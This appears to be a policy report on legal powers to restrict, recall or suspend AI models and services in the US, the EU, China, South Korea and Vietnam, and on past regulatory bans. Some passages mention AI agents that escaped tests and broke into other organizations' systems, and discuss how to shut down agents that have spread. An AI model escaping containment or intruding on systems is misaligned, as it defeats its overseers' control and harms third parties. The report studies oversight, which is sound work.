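State attorneys general can typically ask a court for an injunction under their states' general consumer protection laws. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images that its Grok chatbot was making of real people without their consent. Such a letter isn't legally binding, so Bonta would have had to sue if xAI had refused to comply. A judge could then have prohibited the practice, and the order could have applied to one feature while leaving the rest of Grok running.

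Private parties can go to court too, and a suit filed in November 2026 seeks to block frontier development. Private plaintiffs may face hurdles that an attorney general does not. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, they must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, though the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting resources to fight the practice. Anyone using that law against frontier development would also have to persuade a judge that developing the models is itself an unfair business practice. Even then, an order against future development would not stop models already in use.

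Courts can also authorize action against a running agent. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court's authorization to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked. A similar warrant might let the FBI shut down an AI agent that had spread to other people's machines, but the model behind the agent would remain available.

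### Where the mandates overlap

Consumer protection is the area with the most enforcers, since the FTC and every state attorney general can pursue the same company over the same broken promise. If one agency is satisfied with a company's fix, the others can still act. Anthropic resolved the Commerce Department's concerns in June and received an FTC subpoena in October.

The most serious gap in the law arises when people in the United States can use a model to do great harm but its developer has deceived nobody. Federal prosecutors can charge the person who carries out an attack, but they have no clear way to halt the model beforehand. Export controls affected Fable 5's American users only by accident. No agency can stop a release on the grounds that the developer refused to have the model tested.

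The table applies to hosted models. Export controls generally do not cover software that anyone may download freely, as LawAI notes.

| Body | Developer deceived consumers | Danger from foreign users | Danger from users at home, no deception | Developer refused testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No power | No power | No power | No power |
| NSA and Treasury, under the executive order | No power | No power | No power | No power |
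| CISA | No power | Federal civilian networks only | Federal civilian networks only | No power |
| FTC | Court order or settlement | Doubtful | Arguable, through a court | No power |
| BIS (export controls) | No power | Immediate, but legally contested | No direct power | No power |
| FCC | No power | No power | No power | No power |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | No power | No power | Physical products only | No power |
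| President, under IEEPA | No power | Possible after declaring an emergency | Doubtful | No power |
| State attorneys general | Court order or settlement | Doubtful | Arguable, through a court | No power |

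## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can seek to have a released model restricted, withdrawn or recalled because of the danger it poses, and it can fine a provider that refuses. No American agency holds this power. The Commission exercises it through its AI Office, while national authorities make many of the decisions about products built on a model.

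The first track covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Article 55 imposes the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk," roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

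### From an expert alert to a recall

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can also start the process without one.

The Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's provider, and the provider has to answer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

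Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out the procedures. Testers can get access to the model's weights and the servers that host it, along with any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers did. If it hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

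The power to halt comes in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate," the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
- restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it.

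The last item has no condition of its own, so on a literal reading the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a new safeguard for a systemic risk, but not before it can request a recall. A provider would surely object that the harshest measure cannot require the least evidence, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support this. The courts have not yet settled the point.

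Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Member states cannot veto a recall. Articles 90 to 93 set no deadline for the Commission, so a case could take days or a year.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. An authority must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the measure.

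### Why a "request" is more than a request

A provider has little freedom to decline a measure requested under Article 93, despite the word "request", because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fine applies to a provider that withholds the model from testers. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing an information request is also punishable by itself. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes requests to withdraw or recall a model as a means of enforcing the Act's obligations, in the version printed in Mishcon's *Article 94*.

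Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally inspect the evidence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The fine also has a maximum, which for a company with €40 billion in annual sales is 3%, or €1.2 billion. That might be less than the company would lose by withdrawing its best model from the EU. If it kept refusing, it could presumably be fined again, but Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties, so a recall still depends on the provider carrying it out.

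### Acting before the investigation is over

An emergency may not leave time for an evaluation. Under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, the Commission can order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It can do so on a prima facie finding, meaning that a first examination of the evidence points to a breach. The AI Act has no such article for models.

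Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural rules, rather than the Act itself, allows interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and a prima facie finding is enough to impose them. Unlike the platform law, which ties interim measures to proceedings and requires a fixed, renewable period, Article 5(3) applies before proceedings open and sets no time limit.

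The Commission's authority to create this power for itself is open to question. The AI Act authorizes it to write detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures, but does not mention interim orders. A company could argue that an implementing regulation cannot add a power that the legislators left out. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to seek the same measures without a full finding of infringement, so Article 5(3) only settles the procedure. It could also cite the Camera Care case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them.

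The Commission's position looks defensible, but the first company to receive such an order will probably challenge it in court. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it.

Article 5(3) also requires signs of an infringement, so danger alone is not enough. But a very dangerous model would often be a sign that its provider had failed in its Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The power is harder to use against models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

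### National authorities and the fifteen-day limit

National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check products on sale, oversee AI systems. Under their main procedure, set out in Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it.

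The limit of fifteen working days applies to the company, and only after the authority has found a breach and ordered the company to act. The authority has no deadline for finding a breach. If the company does not act adequately in time, the authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

| Stage | Ordinary breach | Practice the Act prohibits |
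|---|---|---|
| Authority evaluates the system | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other states or the Commission object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission settles a dispute | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

If nobody objects, the national measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and then decide. If it finds the measure justified, the other countries must follow; otherwise the first country must lift it. Until the Commission decides, a hosted product could be blocked in Spain and still running in Portugal for as long as six months.

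Three further articles supplement this procedure. Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. High-risk is the Act's category for uses such as hiring and medical devices. Article 82 lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules. If the provider does not supply what is missing, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

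The procedure covers fewer products than its wording suggests. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of EU law, it is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and also present a risk. A chatbot that helps hackers may be none of these. The 2019 regulation also lets authorities act against a product liable to compromise the health or safety of its users, but the people a hacker attacks are usually not the chatbot's users. The model track is therefore a more promising way to deal with a chatbot that helps hackers.

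### Who decides when the product and the model are both dangerous

Only the Commission can act against a general-purpose model. Article 75 determines who can act against a product built on one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that article in July 2026 to give the AI Office sole authority over two kinds of product. The first is systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its corporate group. The second is AI that is part of, or itself qualifies as, a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, mostly in sectors that already have specialized regulators.

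| Product | Who can halt it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that built its model | AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Another company's app running on the same model | National authority |
| A medical device running on its maker's own model | National authority |
| A power-grid safety system running on its provider's own model | National authority |
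| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Suppose a hiring tool built by a small Dutch company starts giving dangerous answers because of a flaw in an American company's model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Dutch authority could withdraw the tool but could not act against the model, which would keep running in thousands of other products. The AI Office could act against the model, which would affect all of those products. If the Dutch authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can request that information from the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

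When the AI Office supervises a product, it must notify a country's authority before restricting, withdrawing or recalling the product there, but it does not need the authority's consent. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to report whether it will, which is too slow for an emergency.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger sanctions against these products than it has against models. The office can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company delays complying with a decision about these products. The Omnibus did not change Articles 90 to 94, which set out the steps for halting a model. The AI Office could therefore impose daily penalties on a company for failing to withdraw its chatbot, but not for failing to withdraw the underlying model. However, it may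 have fewer legal grounds for acting against the chatbot.

One reason is that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. For listed uses such as hiring, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Perez notes that the Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure," and this requirement was also postponed.

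Since December 2, 2026, the Omnibus has also prohibited companies from supplying systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A halt on these grounds would follow the shorter deadlines for prohibited practices.

### Enforcement since August 2026

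The Commission's powers over models took effect on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. That is a small team for testing the most advanced models from several companies, even with help from outside experts. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

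The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

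The letters' title, "Simple request for information," could mislead a recipient. Under the new rules for products, a company may decline to answer a "simple request," though any answer it gives must be accurate. Model providers, however, must answer requests made under Article 91.

By mid-October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests during the summer and broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. She said one topic was whether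 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

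Under the procedural rules, formal proceedings are a step towards a fine. Opening them would not halt a model, and the Commission can seek a withdrawal or recall without them. It has not announced such a measure against any model. The incidents under investigation were already over when the Commission's powers took effect, so its pace so far is weak evidence of how it would handle an emergency.

The rules for investigating products are also unfinished. On October 12 the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The consultation closed on November 9, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

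### Does the Act cover a company's internal tests?

The outcome of the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin think it does not.

The companies have a good argument from the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission explains in its guidance that the rules apply to providers placing models on the EU market. The exemption also has a practical reason, since developers have to test dangerous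 abilities, sometimes with safeguards reduced, and might test or disclose less if every failed test could lead to a fine.

The Commission can answer that the exemption ends once a model is on the market. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol broadly on July 9. If Sol was already available in the EU at the time of the test, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI might reply that a test version with reduced safeguards was not the model it had released.

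Article 55 gives the Commission a further argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development," as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if providers' duties never covered what happened in the laboratory. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

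A weaker argument is that an agent's reaching the open internet counts as "testing in real world conditions," which the last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes from the exemption. Such an agent is outside the laboratory, but the Act defines this testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned a break-in.

On balance, the Commission has a strong case if the company was testing a model it had already released in the EU, and a weak one if the company never released the model. Its case is somewhere in between if the company released the model after the incident. A recital preserves the provider's obligations once a model reaches the market, so the Commission could at least examine whether the company had dealt with the risks its tests exposed.

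Even if the Commission won this dispute, it would have only limited power to stop a test. It could seek the withdrawal of a released model because of what happened in the laboratory. But a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied, and Article 93 does not clearly allow the Commission to order a halt to internal tests of an unreleased model.

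## Suspension powers in China, South Korea and Vietnam

Perez found binding stop provisions in seven instruments, five of them from China, South Korea and Vietnam. Officials in all three countries can order a company to suspend an AI service, but none of these laws has an equivalent of the EU's Article 93 power over models. In China, several regulators share the power to order a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown. Vietnam has a lead ministry but leaves some powers to unnamed "competent" agencies.

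### Four Chinese regulators

Four Chinese regulators can put pressure on an AI company, each through powers of its own:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and personal data, and registers AI services before they launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecom and internet businesses and keeps the national register of apps.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, investigates cybercrime and enforces network security rules.
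- The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition, advertising and recalls of defective products.

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates cybersecurity oversight, while the industry ministry and the police are responsible for their own areas. If a chatbot leaked its users' conversations, the CAC could act on the breach of personal data, the industry ministry on the app's treatment of users, and the police on the operator's weak security.

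The CAC and six other regulators issued China's main rules on generative AI in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The rules, called the Interim Measures, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The six other regulators included the industry and public security ministries but not the market regulator.

When a provider breaks the rules, Article 21 of the measures requires regulators to first apply any penalties in existing statutes, such as the laws on cybersecurity and personal data. If those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, publicly criticize the provider or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, regulators order it to suspend the service.

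In a serious case, a regulator could apparently suspend a service immediately. Perez describes suspension as the end of this escalation, but the translation he quotes has "or" between refusal and serious circumstances. The measures do not define "serious" or limit how long a suspension can last. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that an earlier draft would also have let regulators impose fines and terminate services, but the final Article 21 dropped both powers.

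Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, report it, and correct the problem through measures such as retraining the model. Chinese law bans much political speech, so this duty covers criticism of the state as well as instructions for making weapons. The duty is poorly suited to an agent that causes harm through actions, such as deleting a company's files, without producing any forbidden text.

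### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

Newer measures took effect on July 15, 2026, for services, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality to give the public continuous emotional interaction. The CAC issued them with four other departments, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026).

Three articles divide responsibility for stopping a service among its provider, the app stores and the regulators. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a "major security threat" to limit the service's functions or stop offering it, and to keep the relevant records. The provider judges for itself whether a threat is major. Article 25 requires app stores to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

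Article 30 gives regulators much the same sequence of powers as the 2023 measures, but also lets them make a provider suspend new registrations. This stops a harmful product from spreading without abruptly cutting off people who depend on it. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the circumstances are serious, regulators order it to stop the service. They can also fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are tiny for a large technology company, so the order to stop is a much greater threat.

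Article 30 lists the cyberspace, development, industry and public security authorities but does not specify which should act first. It also covers only human-like services, so a coding model that helped hackers would fall under the 2023 measures instead.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency plans

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, with a new article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no separate power to halt a model. The law's general penalties are much heavier than those in the AI measures. For some violations, such as failing to stop the spread of prohibited content, regulators can suspend a business, close its website or app, or revoke its license. The maximum fine is 10 million yuan.

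The law also lets authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. That would cut off everyone in the area, but a hosted model would keep running for users elsewhere.

The State Council's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. A 2017 plan sorts cybersecurity incidents into four levels of severity and gives the CAC's office the coordinating role. These plans make it more likely that officials would know who was leading the response, but an agency that wanted to halt a model would still need a statute that allowed it.

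### Why registration gives the CAC more leverage

The CAC's strongest influence over an AI company comes before launch. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, a developer sends test results and other documents to its provincial cyberspace office, then waits for the CAC to register the service. A 2024 technical document, the Basic Safety Requirements, sets the standards for these tests, including that a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

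A regulator can suspend a service under Article 21 only after a violation, and only if the company refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious. But the CAC can delay a registration just by asking for more tests. The company loses sales while it waits and will need the CAC's approval again for later products, so it has a strong reason to agree to an informal request to take down a model it has already released.

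Under the Basic Safety Requirements, a company that builds a service on somebody else's foundation model must choose a registered one. If the CAC canceled the registration of a popular foundation model, the companies using it would presumably have to switch. Perez is right that the document contains no power to halt a model, but canceling a model's registration could have a similar effect. There is no well-known case of the CAC using registration this way.

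Providers of human-like services must also file a safety assessment with the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The second assessment could reveal harms too rare to notice among a few hundred testers.

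### Halts in practice

Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect. It told developers that such apps needed permits, including a license from the industry ministry. The ministry, like the CAC, can therefore keep a product off the market by withholding approval, and app stores may act before anyone orders them to.

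Local offices have also suspended services. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing made an AI writing website turn off text generation for 15 days because of illegal content. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a national campaign in 2025. That total does not separate products that officials shut down from those they treated more leniently.

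These cases suggest that Chinese authorities can quickly remove small products. None involved the main model of a leading developer, so they are weak evidence of how the authorities would handle a model that hospitals or banks relied on.

### South Korea's two separate powers

South Korea's emergency power dates from 2020 and is in Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of a central administrative agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to.

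The official does not have to investigate first or find that anyone broke the law, so a request could go out within minutes. But the trigger is narrow. It would cover a medical system about to give patients lethal doses, but probably not a model emptying bank accounts. The reach is broader than in China, because the Act describes an emergency shutdown as stopping both the technology and the services it provides to others, which could cover a hosted model.

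The company may not have built an emergency shutdown mechanism. South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT can publish protective measures that include one, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that ignored the recommendation might later argue that its inability to shut down was good cause for not complying with a suspension order. This matters less for a hosted model, which its provider can take offline anyway, than for a robot or an agent that runs across several companies' servers.

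The newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 22, 2026, works more slowly. Under Article 40, the same minister can demand data or send investigators if an AI company may have breached certain duties. These include labeling AI-generated content, managing the risks of the largest models, and providing human oversight of "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare. If the investigation finds a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

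Such an order can amount to a halt. A company selling a diagnostic system without the required human oversight might have to withdraw it until the oversight was in place. Under Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority can also act against a dangerous system that complies with every duty, but the minister could not use Article 40 to do this. Disobeying an order carries a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

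The newer Act barely connects with the older one. According to Perez, it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision for funding research into how to carry one out. But the science minister also heads a central agency, so the same person could request a shutdown under Article 60 and then investigate under Article 40. South Korea's privacy regulator relied on neither Act when it suspended DeepSeek's app in 2025, the country's best-known action against an AI service.

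### Vietnam's lead ministry

Vietnam's AI law took effect on March 1, 2026. Under Article 12, the developer and the provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. "Competent State management agencies" can also demand a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary," even if the company is already responding.

Article 30 partly identifies those agencies. In the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead agency for AI. Other ministries coordinate with it, and provincial governments (People's Committees) manage AI within their own territory. If a hospital's diagnostic system failed, the science ministry, the health ministry and the province might each have a claim to act under Article 12.

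Article 35 grants a temporary power over systems that were already operating when the law took effect. Their providers have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the "authority in charge of artificial intelligence," presumably the science ministry, can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

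Perez contrasts this risk-based trigger with Article 12, which requires an incident. Article 3 narrows the difference by defining a serious incident as an event that causes significant harm or "poses a risk" of it. A near miss would therefore be enough for Article 12, although a worrying test result might not be.

A decree that took effect in May 2026 appears to define a serious incident more narrowly than the law does. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, the incident must already have had consequences such as death, major property damage or severe disruption of public services. A company following the decree might not report a near miss. The science ministry could still rely on the law's broader definition, but it would have to learn about the near miss some other way.

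Reports may also arrive too late. A provider has 72 hours to send a preliminary report after confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and five working days for other serious incidents. It must file through a national online portal, which had not launched by June 5, 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The government had not announced a formal alternative either.

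Article 10 also lets the authorities suspend the use of a system if an inspection finds that the provider misreported its risk level. Vietnam's cybersecurity law allows officials to suspend or shut down information systems and revoke domain names. LuatVietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), which the Ministry of Public Security proposed, sets out the procedures for these measures and requires written approval before officials use any of them.

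The police may also notice an attack before the science ministry does. In urgent cases, their cybersecurity units can start monitoring a system at once and tell its operator within 24 hours, according to the official text, Công Báo's *Quy định chi tiết một số điều và biện pháp thi hành* (2026).

The halting powers in the AI law apply to systems. Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* that the decree's risk categories cover a model only when it is part of a particular system. However, the law's definition of a developer includes a company that trains a model, and Article 12 requires developers to help stop a system after a serious incident. An agency could therefore ask a model's developer to cut off one dangerous product.

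Vietnam's government may also gain some technical ability to stop systems directly. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, partly to keep them under control. The prime minister decides which applications this covers. Officials could disconnect an application on state-owned servers without the provider's help. But the national infrastructure also includes privately owned facilities, where officials would need the owner to act.

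### How the powers compare

| Provision | Who gives the order | Trigger | Speed | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 measures, Article 21 | Several regulators, within their own duties | Violation, plus refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | After a deadline, but possibly at once in serious cases | Service |
| China, 2026 measures, Article 30 | Cyberspace, industry or public security authorities | Same as above | Same as above | Human-like service |
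| South Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Immediate in principle | Technology and services, perhaps including a hosted model |
| South Korea, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | Violation of the AI Framework Act | After an investigation | The activity that breaks the law |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent agencies, with the science ministry in the lead | Serious incident | No deadline for officials | System |
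| Vietnam, Article 35 | Probably the science ministry | Risk of serious harm | No deadline for officials | System already in use before March 2026 |

### Would scattered authority fail in an emergency?

Perez argues that dividing the power to halt among several agencies makes a difficult job harder. Somebody has to contact every company involved in stopping an agent, decide the order in which they act and check that the agent has stopped. He doubts that South Korea's emergency power could work in practice, because no institution is dedicated to using it. He accepts that a single authority would face the same coordination problem, but responsibility for solving it would be clear.

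One argument for giving several agencies the power to halt a dangerous model is redundancy. If three agencies each have a 50% chance of acting in time, and their decisions are independent, at least one will act in time in seven out of eight emergencies on average. An agency that is slow, understaffed or too close to the company cannot block the others.

This reply is weak because it assumes that the three agencies are independent. All three may depend on the same developer for their evidence, and each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Perez describes how a man got caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. But Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine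 out of ten public conflicts, so shared responsibility does not usually lead to inaction.

Unlike passersby, government agencies can be required by law to watch for danger and answer a call. Article 60 permits South Korean agencies to act but gives them no such duty, so Perez's criticism is persuasive there. It is less persuasive for China, where the CAC has a coordinating role and already knows the companies through registration. Vietnam falls in between, because the science ministry clearly leads but its reporting system was still unfinished in June.

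Redundancy also helps more with starting a halt than with ending one. If South Korea's health ministry and police both asked a company to shut down the same model, and only the health ministry was later satisfied with the repairs, Article 60 would not specify whether the company could switch the model back on. Each additional agency with this power also raises the chance of a mistaken halt. South Korea could keep the benefit of redundancy by letting every agency request a shutdown but making one responsible for carrying it out and deciding when it ends.

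## Privacy and communications regulators that have stopped AI services

Since 2023, privacy and communications regulators have taken several AI services off national markets, usually within about two weeks of a problem becoming public. They relied on laws about personal data and online content rather than laws about dangerous AI.

The table counts the time to restoration from the day of the order, block or suspension. Brazil's order differs from the others because it stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' data, not from offering a released model.

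| Agency and target | Legal basis | Stated danger | Time to act | Time to restoration | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, ChatGPT (2023) | GDPR Article 58(2)(f) | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | 10 days from a data leak | 29 days | Privacy notices, opt-outs, age gate |
| Italy's data protection authority, DeepSeek (2025) | GDPR Article 58(2)(f) | Unexplained use of personal data, storage in China | 2 days from first inquiry | No formal restoration, but the website was working in December 2025 | Removed its app from Italian stores |
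| South Korea's privacy commission, DeepSeek (2025) | Recommendation, not an order | Sending users' prompts abroad | 8 days from announcing an investigation | 72 days | Korean privacy policy, opt-out, age checks |
| Brazil's data protection authority, Meta (2024) | General data protection law | Training on personal data, including children's | 6 days from Meta's policy change | 59 days, except for minors' data | Direct notices, simpler opt-out |
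| Indonesia's communications ministry, Grok (2026) | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Sexual deepfakes | About two weeks after the images began to spread | 22 days | Extra safeguards against misuse |
| Malaysia's communications regulator, Grok (2026) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Sexual deepfakes | About two weeks after the images began to spread | Nearly two weeks | Extra safeguards against misuse |

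### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 20, 2023, a software flaw let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023), the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

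The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and his colleagues ratified it on April 8. On April 11 they published nine demands in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, let people object to the use of their data, and correct or erase false information about them. It also had to ask users their age. ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days before the deadline.

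OpenAI knew exactly what it had to fix, whereas Anthropic had no public standard setting this out in June 2026. But none of the seven conditions required OpenAI to reduce what the model could do. The age gate relied on the age users entered, and the Garante deferred proper age verification to a later plan.

The Garante was much slower to fine OpenAI. It imposed a €15 million fine in November 2024, which the Court of Rome annulled on March 18, 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction, which had passed to Ireland's regulator before the Garante decided on the fine. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it did not annul the 2023 ban.

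The Garante gave DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, even less time. It asked DeepSeek for information on January 28, 2025. The company replied the next day that EU data protection law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. On January 30, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The website still worked that day for people who had already registered.

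DeepSeek's chatbot was still working more than ten months after an Italian regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Officials at a second regulator, the competition and consumer authority AGCM, chatted with it on December 10, 2025, according to the authority's decision, AGCM (2025). They were investigating whether the company warned users adequately about false answers, and they accepted its promise to add warnings in Italian.

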